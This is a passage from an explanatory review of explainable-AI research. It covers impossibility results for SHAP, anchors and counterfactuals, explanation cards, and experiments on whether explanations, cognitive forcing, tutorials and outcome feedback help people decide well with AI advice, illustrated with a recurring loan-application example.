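| SHAP | Any decision tree | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor | Any decision tree, for precision below 100% | The tree has limited depth, or precision is 100% |

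Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. For anchors, this requires that their regions do not overlap. The results hold even for SHAP on additive models built from deep trees, where each attribution is exactly the centred height of a feature's curve. Someone who knows the curve's height at $4,000 still cannot infer anything certain about its height at $4,001.

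If a model is known to be simple, its output for one case can support conclusions about similar cases. Suppose a bank guarantees that a $1,000 change in savings never changes the score by more than 2 points, and reports that an applicant would score 70 with $14,000 in savings. If the threshold for approval is 60, she can be sure of approval with savings from $9,000 to $19,000, as long as her other features stay the same.

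An explanation can be true even if the theorems apply to it. The bank's statement about $14,000 is true, and a true statement about one changed case may be enough to contest a past decision. The theorems also don't cover every local explanation. A counterfactual is informative if no closer one exists, because everyone nearer to the applicant then gets the same decision as the applicant, but most search methods can't guarantee that they have found the closest one. A sufficient reason that a solver has proved is also informative, because it is an anchor with 100% precision.

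The results also concern what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Banks do not choose models at random from all differentiable functions, so an applicant may reasonably think it unlikely that a model approves people only at $14,000. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions about what is likely to future work. They accept that explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. Their proofs cover tabular data, not text or images.

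### Which way to change a feature

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, had already proved a related result about the narrower question of how the output changes when one feature varies near its value in the case. The result applies to methods that are *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and the reference output. It is linear if, in a model without interactions between features, each feature's attribution depends only on how the output varies with that feature.

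Two models with a single feature show the problem. An applicant has $5,000 in savings, and the reference has none. In model A, the score starts at 40 and rises by 4 points for every $1,000. In model B, it also starts at 40, but rises by 8 points per $1,000 up to $4,000 and then falls by 12 points per $1,000. Both models give the reference 40 points and the applicant 60, so both methods attribute +20 to her savings. Saving more would raise her score under model A but lower it under model B.

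The theorem treats the recipient's conclusion as a statistical test of a claim such as "raising this feature raises the score". *Specificity* is the chance of accepting the claim when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the chance of rejecting it when it is false, each for the least favourable model. If the model can be as flexible as an ordinary neural network, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

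A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They moved single features up and down by up to 10% of their range and compared the real effects with those the attributions suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. This is strong evidence against using Shapley values to advise people on what to change, though they were never defined as such advice.

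Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can reliably detect whether a small enough change affects the output, whereas Günther and colleagues class gradients as uninformative. The results are compatible, because a gradient is correct at the applicant's position but does not show how far from that position it still holds.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. Ana's question about savings takes only one run, but checking whether any of ten pixels in a watermark affect a diagnosis takes many more. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch a real effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly.

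### Stating where an explanation holds

The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose supply the missing information about how far an explanation extends. One example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data from the days of the Deutschmark. The tree refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the counterfactual is to save 100 DM. The card adds four things:

- The advice stays valid with savings above 100 DM, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.
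- Housing and other loans make no difference.
- Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may lead to another refusal.
- Applicants under 26.5 who have no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

Few applicants would guess the condition about the checking account. Someone who opened both accounts on the same day might lose the loan by following advice that leaves it out.

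A program can find these limits by following the tree to the leaf that the changed applicant reaches and collecting the tests along the way. Everyone with the same results on those tests gets the loan. For Ana, the path to approval tests for a high income and then for savings. She would read on her card that savings will get her the loan as long as her income stays high, and that her payment record will not matter.

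The counterfactual now covers a region instead of a single point, which makes it informative by the definition above. The region may still be too small to be useful, but the card shows its size. A model that combines hundreds of trees has no single path from which to read the limits, so the provider would need another way to find and prove them.

In a heart-disease example, a plot of patients' SHAP attributions for age sloped upwards, which suggested that the predicted risk rose with age. For one patient it fell, because a change in age also altered the attributions of other features. A card for SHAP therefore varies the age of each of the 50 most similar patients in the model and draws the largest and smallest changes as dotted lines around the plot. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to predict what a change in age would do.

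Even a card that makes SHAP informative may leave much uncertain about the model's outputs. Suppose a model's outputs run from 0 to 1, a patient scores 0.5, and the card guarantees that the attributions of similar patients differ from hers by no more than 0.4 in total. This counts as informative because it rules out scores below 0.1 and above 0.9 for those patients, but the doctor still wouldn't know whether the model classifies them as healthy or sick. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people who receive a card draw fewer wrong conclusions than those who receive only the explanation.

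## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

An accurate explanation of a model may not help the person making the decision. An officer who reads that the missed payment lowered Ana's score by 30 points might remember her hospital stay and reconsider the refusal, or might see the explanation as another reason to agree with the system. Experiments can show which reaction is more common, but their results depend heavily on what they compare and measure.

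### Choosing the comparison

Some experiments compare people who get AI advice and an explanation with people who work alone, which measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. To measure the effect of the explanation alone, an experiment also needs a group that gets the advice without an explanation. The AI's accuracy on its own also matters, because it shows whether people using the AI make more accurate decisions than the AI would by itself.

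Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier experiments in which AI advice with explanations had made people more accurate. In every one, the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, they got 51.1% right alone and 74.6% right with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 87% right.

Accuracy can also hide a change in *overreliance*, which means following advice when it is wrong. Suppose that loan officers review 100 past applications whose correct decisions the bank knows, and that the system's advice is right for 80 of them:

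| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 68 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 78 |

The explanation makes the officers more willing to accept any advice. Accuracy stays at 78%, but overreliance rises from 50% to 70%. In a survey, the officers might say that they trust the system more and like using it, and a bank that relied on the survey would think the explanation had worked.

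### Does seeing the formula help people spot a model's mistakes?

Part of the appeal of readable models is that users should be able to notice when they go wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and those with a model saw the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or just its output. The two-feature formula was

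price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, people who saw this formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following the predictions more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate on average than the participants.

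The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula priced it at $1,516,000 because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, even with only one bedroom. People who saw a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who saw only the price. A second experiment, with all prices divided by ten, had the same result.

This is odd, because the formula makes the flaw visible. Participants could also see the number of bedrooms, which the two-feature model ignored. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula took up so much attention that people overlooked the strange layout, and two more experiments support this explanation. The formula did no harm when participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model. The harm returned when they saw the model straight away, but it largely disappeared if a message pointed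 out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

The participants were members of the public working with one simple model, so experienced valuers might do better. Reading the formula did help the researchers, who used it to design apartments that the model would misprice. A readable model may therefore be more useful to someone who studies it before anyone uses it, like the doctors who found the asthma rule, than to someone working through one case after another.

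### Explanations that make advice more convincing

In the earlier experiments that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI was usually so much more accurate than people that human judgment could add little. For their own study, with 1,626 people, they chose questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right.

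Some participants worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most supported the AI's answer. For logic questions, the explanation was a short argument that a person had written. Participants judging reviews earned a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they could not achieve by always agreeing with the AI.

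On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, more often than either they or the AI alone. When they also saw highlighting that explained the answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other tasks either.

The average combined two opposite effects, much as in the loan example. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, the highlighting improved accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes about books, and Bansal and colleagues think participants may have learned to rely on the AI less.

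Better explanations did not solve the problem. Highlights chosen by a person worked no better than LIME's. The team also tried an adaptive version that highlighted evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was relatively unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. One difficulty is that the AI was right about 18 of the 25 reviews on which it was less sure, so people who became more suspicious could reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

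For beer reviews, 70% of participants who had the adaptive version with hand-picked highlights still said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the answer and confidence. The team also asked participants how they had used the AI. In a sample of replies from people who had seen explanations, about 5% said they used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, and 9% said they used them to skim the text faster.

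### Making people think before they accept advice

Explanations may fail to improve decisions partly because people don't examine each one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and that the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. They tested *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a system to stop people from quickly accepting the AI's advice and make them think about the case.

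The 199 participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each suggested replacement. Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note about the AI's confidence. The forcing designs required participants to click a button to see the advice, make an initial decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

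The results for choosing which ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice with an explanation found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with about half the time on their own. Forcing reversed less than half of this drop in accuracy, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

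Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged, and people did worse than the AI, which was right 75% of the time, with or without forcing. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people who saw its advice at once were correct about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% in the forcing groups. That difference could be due to chance, but if real, it would cancel most of the gain from forcing. Forcing did not significantly reduce overreliance for the complete decision, which included choosing the best replacement.

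When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least. Designs that forced people to think also mainly helped those who said they enjoy demanding mental work. A company that chose the design its users said they preferred could easily end up with one that encourages them to rely too much on the AI.

Everyone who had the AI also had an explanation, so the experiment can't show what the explanation added to the advice. It shows that the timing of advice can matter, which fits the apartment experiment, where people made their own estimates first. A bank could ask its officers to write down their view of an application before seeing the score. An officer who had already noted Ana's hospital stay might be less likely to forget it when the system recommended a refusal. This takes time, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest using such measures only in the cases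 where they are most likely to help.

### How large is the average effect?

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles on decisions that were either right or wrong. Scores on different tasks are hard to compare, so the analysis divides each difference between groups by the *standard deviation*, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

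People who received advice with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no support, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the same kind of advice without an explanation. Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice itself.

In the beer-review experiment, the scores of people with the AI had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would be about half a point, or one more correct decision in every 200. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would score higher than a randomly chosen person without them about 53 times in 100. For the effect of 0.52, it would be 64 times in 100.

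Even the small effect may be too high. Haag rated each study's *risk of bias*, using a standard checklist that asks, for example, whether researchers assigned participants to groups at random and whether they reported all the results they had planned to. The studies with the highest risk found the largest benefits:

| Effect of adding an explanation to advice | Standard deviations | 95% interval |
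|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar cases and other examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The interval now includes zero, but the data rule out a large average benefit.

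Haag found no significant difference between the types of explanation. Attributions are the only type in the table whose interval excludes zero, but the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include the effect of attributions. A bank therefore can't conclude from these results that officers would do better with Shapley values than with counterfactuals.

The analysis covers only accuracy, not time saved or an applicant's ability to challenge a decision. It also excludes experiments that showed explanations only after a task to help people with the next one. The next section covers this kind of learning, including a re-analysis that separates results by whether participants got outcome feedback.

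### When people and AI do better together

If explanations make little difference on average, something else must explain why people working with an AI sometimes do better than the AI alone and sometimes do worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for causes in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

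On average, people and AI working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, although they did 0.64 better than people alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Whether the AI explained its output or stated its confidence did not significantly affect the combination's performance.

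Two tasks from one experiment show the pattern. They used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can tell when to overrule the AI. Someone who knows birds will notice an absurd answer about one, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no good way to tell which advice to reject. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments did not assign people different levels of skill.

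The kind of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does. They gained 0.19 when people had to create something, such as a text or an image, but this gain was not statistically significant and came from only 34 of the 370 results. In almost all the experiments, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

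AI systems have become much more accurate since 2023, so they probably now outperform people on more tasks. The findings suggest that human review will more often lower accuracy on those tasks, with or without explanations. There can still be good reasons for a person to decide, such as legal responsibility or facts the system lacks, like Ana's hospital stay.

### How much could an explanation have helped?

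When an explanation doesn't improve people's decisions in an experiment, the explanation may have been bad, people may have used it badly, or there may have been no room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities by comparing people with an ideal reader, who knows the exact probability of each outcome given the available information and always makes the decision with the best expected result.

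Such a reader gains nothing from an explanation. A program computes the explanation from the case and the model's prediction, so it contains no information that these do not already contain. If R is the ideal reader's expected score, then

R(case, prediction, explanation) = R(case, prediction)

An ideal officer reading Ana's file would already have taken full account of the missed payment, so a sentence pointing it out would change nothing. An explanation can therefore help only people who make imperfect use of the information they have. Every real officer does, but how much they could gain from an explanation varies from task to task.

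Suppose that 60% of a bank's past applicants repaid their loans, so that approving everybody would be right 60% of the time. An ideal reader of the files would be right 80% of the time. Officers who see the files and the system's advice are right 74% of the time, and with explanations they reach 76%. Assume also that an ideal reader who saw only the officers' decisions could do no better than follow them. The framework then gives three values:

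| Value | What it measures | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | The most that anyone could gain by using the files | 80 − 60 = 20 points |
| Human-complementary | The part of this that the officers' decisions do not yet capture | 80 − 74 = 6 points |
| Behavioural | What the officers actually gain from the explanation | 76 − 74 = 2 points |

The gain of 2 points is a third of the 6 points by which the officers could still have improved, though it is small compared with the 20 points that the files are worth. If the officers had already been right 79% of the time, even a perfect explanation could have added only one point.

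Guo and colleagues also measure how much an ideal reader who knew only the person's decisions could learn about the right answer from the explanation. They applied this measure to the beer and book reviews from Bansal and colleagues' study. Participants already judged the reviews well, and most of the explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what their decisions already reflected. For example, highlighting "delicious" in a beer review adds little for someone who has just read the word. The measured effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

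This shows that the explanations could do little to help people directly, which the researchers could have found out before recruiting anyone to test them. The explanations may still have been of some use, because one that adds no information could lead someone to reread a passage they had misunderstood.

Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people had much more room to improve, because they were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews without explanations. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

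However, highlighting *random* words raised it by 7 points. The margins of error for random and real highlights overlap, so much of the benefit may not have come from what the highlights revealed about the model. They may have made people read more carefully, or made the AI seem more competent and its advice easier to accept. Without the random highlights for comparison, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the explanation.

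The calculations need many cases with known correct answers. For text and images, similar cases must also be grouped, because an ideal reader who treated each one as unique could memorise the answers. The results depend partly on this grouping. Guo and colleagues already knew how both experiments had turned out, so they have yet to show that the framework can predict a new result.

Before paying for an explanation system, a bank could give its loan officers a sample of old applications with the automated advice but no explanations, and compare their decisions with the best decisions possible from the information in the files. If the two are already close, the bank would do better to look for information that is not in the files, such as the reason for a missed payment.

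## Explanations for people still learning a system

A loan officer new to the bank has seen few of the system's decisions and has to guess how it will treat other applicants. A *mental model* is a user's own picture of how a system works and where it fails. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, distinguish *functional* models, which cover how to use a system, from *structural* ones, which cover how and why it works. An officer with a functional model can enter an application and read the score, while one with a structural model also knows how savings would affect that score.

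Building a structural model from the reasons for single decisions is slow and risky. Suppose the new officer's first case is Ana, and the explanation is that her missed payment took off 30 points. That is true, but the officer might conclude that the bank refuses people who have missed a payment and approves everyone else. This rule is right for only five of the eight kinds of applicant. It is wrong about Carla, whom the bank approved despite a missed payment, and about low earners with clean records, whom the bank refuses.

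In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) warn that people infer things an explanation does not convey, and propose pairing explanations to reduce these misunderstandings. For example, the bank could show the officer Carla's approval next to Ana's refusal.

### Measuring a mental model

The most direct test is to show people new cases and ask what the system will decide. The officer in the example would get five out of eight. Another test is to ask when the system will be wrong. Someone can do perfectly on the first test and badly on the second, because a person who knows the loan formula by heart may not know that a missed payment means little if the applicant was in hospital. An officer who has to accept or reject the system's advice has more need to know when it will be wrong than to predict what it will decide.

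Researchers also use quizzes. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza's team asked six multiple-choice questions about a music recommender and calculated

score = Σ correctness × confidence

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Confidence ranges from 1 to 4, depending on how many of the four options the person could rule out. The total ranges from −24 to 24, and people who are sure of a wrong answer lose more than people who guess.

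Asking people whether they understand a system can be unreliable. Chromik (2021), in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, reports that explanations can give people without training in machine learning an illusion of understanding.

### Explaining the whole system

The wording of a single explanation affects how much people learn about a system. In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed over 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with automatically generated explanations, then tested how well they understood it. Explanations of why the system did something led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it did not do something else led to lower understanding, though people still performed adequately. Miller found that people ask contrastive questions, but the answer they want about one case may not teach them the most about the system.

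A newcomer can also get an overview of the whole model. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) asked how *sound* and how *complete* such explanations should be. An explanation is sound to the extent that what it says about the system is true, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. "The missed payment took off 30 points" is sound but incomplete. The linear surrogate fitted to all eight kinds of applicant covers every feature, but it is less sound because every score it gives is off by 5 points.

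Their study used a working music recommender that took five artists a participant liked, found 15 people with similar tastes among 200,000 listeners, and looked up which other artists those people played. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. The most complete explanations included a flow chart of this process and listed all 15 listeners, while the least complete left out the chart and listed five. The soundest explanations showed some of the actual trees. For less sound versions, the team trained surrogates like TREPAN's trees to imitate the 100, using either a single tree or a tree with only one test.

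Seventeen people each received one of four combinations and explained why they thought the system had recommended each song. The team counted their correct statements, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Three of the four best scores came from people who received explanations that were both highly sound and highly complete. People who received sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores. They spent their time on the complicated trees and never learned how these fitted into the rest of the process.

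Few people referred to the flow chart, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other explanation. People seemed to learn nothing about how the system worked from statements of its certainty, and only two participants mentioned them. People with the one-test trees trusted their explanations least. One of them could not understand why the explanation kept mentioning only loudness.

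With four or five people per group, these results are suggestive at best, but they count against the common practice of giving users only one short reason. Every participant, even those given the fullest explanations, at some point assumed that the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. An overview should therefore also list what the system ignores, which for the loan model would include job offers and hospital stays.

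A full overview can be too much to read at once. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared ways of describing the data behind a model. People who could open the details step by step took in much more than people who got a summary, and reported a similar mental load. People shown all the details at once were not consistently better at criticising the system than people who got a summary. Participants found the summaries more comfortable, but comfort is a poor reason to choose a summary for someone who has to oversee the system.

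### First impressions last

The timing of an overview matters because people hold on to their first mental model. In *Tell Me More?*, 62 people used an adjustable internet radio station that chose songs for them. Everyone had a 15-minute introduction to the controls. About half also spent 15 minutes learning how the system worked, including how it determined that two artists were similar and where it got the words it used to describe artists.

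The group with the extra lesson did better on the quiz both immediately after the lesson and five days later. Neither group's average score changed significantly over those five days, although people had used the radio at home and heard how it responded to their adjustments. But the group without the lesson became more confident. Although their mental models were still worse after five days, their average rating of their own understanding had risen from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the other group's 5.3.

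*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* cites an earlier study by Tullio and colleagues that found something similar with software that predicted whether office workers were available. When users saw evidence against their idea of how the software worked, they often tried to fit the evidence into that idea. An officer who thinks missed payments always lead to refusal could explain away Carla's approval by assuming she knows someone at the bank.

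People with better mental models at the end, as measured by quiz scores, were no more satisfied with their radio stations. Those whose scores had improved most found the effort of adjusting the station more worthwhile, but improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation between people. The extra lesson did not seem to overwhelm anyone, as the two groups reported similar mental demands.

### Trying out changes

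A *what-if tool* lets users change a case and run the model again, as TalkToModel does in a chat. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier reviews which found that most explanations are still static, and that interactive ones mostly let users ask for more detail or simulate changes.

What people learn depends on which case they start from. An officer who adds savings to the case of a low earner with a clean record will see the score rise from 40 to 50, and may conclude that savings are worth 10 points. Starting from Ben's case, the officer would see a rise from 60 to 90. Someone who changes one feature at a time in one case can't discover that income and savings interact. A tool for beginners could instead suggest pairs of cases like these and ask for a prediction before showing each score, so that users can see when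 their mental model is wrong.

The radio study gives a reason not to leave people to explore a system alone, but it was a hard test because a new song shows the effect of a change much less clearly than a new score does. Newcomers, like applicants who ask their own what-if questions, may also not know which changes are worth trying.

### Tutorials drawn from a model

A tutorial solves this problem by choosing the cases for the learner. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) presents tutorials that teach people to spot fake hotel reviews, a task at which most people do little better than chance. The study used 800 real reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 written by people who had only imagined a stay. A simple linear model told them apart 86% of the time.

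One tutorial was a list of guidelines based on published findings, such as that real reviews say more about the room and its location. The others used ten practice reviews. Learners judged each review, then saw the right answer and the model's answer, with the ten words that mattered most to the model in colour. The team compared three ways to choose the reviews:

- At random.
- With SP-LIME, which picks reviews that together contain as many of the model's important words as possible.
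- With *spaced repetition*, which counts a word only if it appears in two reviews at least three places apart. A word in reviews 2 and 6 counts, but a word in reviews 2 and 3 does not.

In the first experiment, 480 people each judged 20 new reviews without help. Those who had taken a tutorial got about 60% right. Every tutorial group did better than the group without one, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and the random examples. Selecting the examples carefully did not help. About 90% of the people who had both guidelines and spaced examples called their tutorial useful, although they did no better than the others.

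In a second experiment, another 480 people took the combined tutorial and then judged reviews with different kinds of help. Colouring words green for real and red for fake raised accuracy to about 70%. Highlighting the same words in a single colour, which hid whether each word suggested a real or fake review, did not significantly help. Adding the model's answer to the red and green words made no significant difference either. In a third experiment, people did better with coloured words if they had first taken a tutorial. Words from the linear model also helped people more than words from a neural network that was right 91% of the time.

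Interviews with 16 students suggest why the gains were small. All 12 who had seen practice reviews were confused about why certain words counted as signs of a fake, and seven simply memorised words or matched patterns. One had learned that "Chicago is deceptive". The word is probably a sign of a fake because people who imagine a stay have no specific places to mention, so they name the city. Someone who knows this could see that "Chicago" might be a sign of a genuine review if the hotel is in New York, where it could be a specific comparison. Medical students who learned from GUIDON had the same trouble with rules that came without reasons.

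The tutorials also left out the model's mistakes. The model had classified all ten practice reviews correctly, so learners saw no reason to doubt it.

### Teaching people where a system fails

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents an algorithm that chooses practice cases to teach people when to rely on an AI. It assumes that people handle a new case as they learned to handle similar ones, so each practice case covers a neighbourhood of cases like it. The algorithm repeatedly adds the case and neighbourhood that would prevent the most mistakes.

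Suppose officers followed the bank's system on 50 past applications from seasonal workers and it was wrong about 20, while officers deciding alone would have been wrong about eight. A lesson to ignore the system's advice for seasonal workers would then prevent 12 mistakes. If a lesson about students would prevent five, the algorithm teaches the one about seasonal workers first.

The experiment used questions about Wikipedia passages and a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. After each of nine practice questions, learners saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples, then wrote down a rule. In the test, the 50 people taught this way scored 58.2 out of 100, and 50 who were not scored 57.6. The comparison put the taught group at a disadvantage, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to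 use it.

Only 25 of the 50 learners wrote down the right lessons, such as that the AI was bad at questions about a particular topic. Those 25 scored 62.8, and the others scored 53.5. The lessons may have raised their scores, but more attentive people would probably both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore stopped asking learners to work out the lessons. The new method has four steps:

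1. Record how people answer alone, how the AI answers, and when people follow it.
2. Search for groups of similar cases in which people follow the AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should follow it.
3. Have a language model describe each group by comparing cases inside and outside it. Find the cases that fit the description worst and have the model revise it.
4. Give learners a practice case from each group, then the right answer, the description, and advice to use or ignore the AI in such cases.

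In one example, the description initially covered highways at night in any weather. The search then found a busy city street at night that resembled this description but was outside the group. After two revisions, the description specified a clear, uncongested highway.

In the main test, people had to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs. People working alone were right 78.5% of the time, and the AI alone 79.0%. People using the AI were right 77.2% of the time without the lessons and 82.6% after taking them. A version that found its groups with an older method and left out the descriptions reached 80.4%, which was not a significant improvement. Showing the advice again during the test did not help people who had taken the lessons.

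The same method had no effect on multiple-choice exam questions, where people were right about 75% of the time with or without lessons. The AI was far better than people at this task, and its written explanations sometimes indicated that it was unsure, so there may have been little left to teach. People who saw the advice during the test but had no lessons were right 69.8% of the time, though this drop could be due to chance.

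Everyone in these experiments also received a *human-AI card*, a one-page summary of what information the AI uses, what data it learned from, and how accurate the AI and people are. The card for the traffic-light task gave an accuracy of 90% for photographs with more than five traffic lights and 62% for those with one to four. A bank could produce such a card with little effort by counting mistakes in different groups of past applicants, excluding those the model was trained on. The experiments can't show how much the card helped, because every group received it.

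In 2025, Rieger and colleagues reported that explaining an AI's weaknesses helped people and AI perform better together in a dynamic control task, in which the situation keeps changing as people act. This fits the traffic-light result. But these methods can describe only the weaknesses that show up in the records. For example, if the records don't mention why payments were late, an algorithm won't find that the system is unfair to people who paid late because they were in hospital.

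### Learning from outcomes

*Outcome feedback* means telling people the correct answer after each case. It lets them discover for themselves when a system is wrong, but most experiments leave it out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had combined. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten gave outcome feedback.

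The table uses the same measure as the original review, in standard deviations. Zero means that people and AI together did as well as the better of the two alone:

| | Results | Joint performance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All studies, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
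| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two did alone. With both explanations and feedback, they seem to have done better, though the interval includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what turns out to be true.

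This is plausible, but none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the link is only a correlation. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from four studies, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. In one of them, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations brought no significant gain. Its tasks suited people and AI about equally well, which makes it easier for the two to do better together. However, when Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the original review's other factors added in turn, the direction of the effect stayed the same.

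In experiments published in 2024, Ahn and colleagues varied how readable the model was and whether people received feedback on outcomes. Making the model readable did not reliably increase people's trust in it, while outcome feedback had a larger and more consistent effect. Both had only modest effects on how well people did the task. Feedback can therefore change people's trust in a system much more than it improves their decisions, so a bank that tries it should measure the decisions.

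People also need quick and accurate feedback to learn anything, and feedback in lending is neither. A borrower may take years to repay or default, by which time the officer has forgotten the case and the bank may have replaced the model. Officers can practice on old applications without the wait, because the bank can tell them immediately how each loan turned out. But the bank knows this only for people who got a loan, so an officer can learn from old cases when to doubt an approval, but very little about when to doubt a refusal like Ana's.
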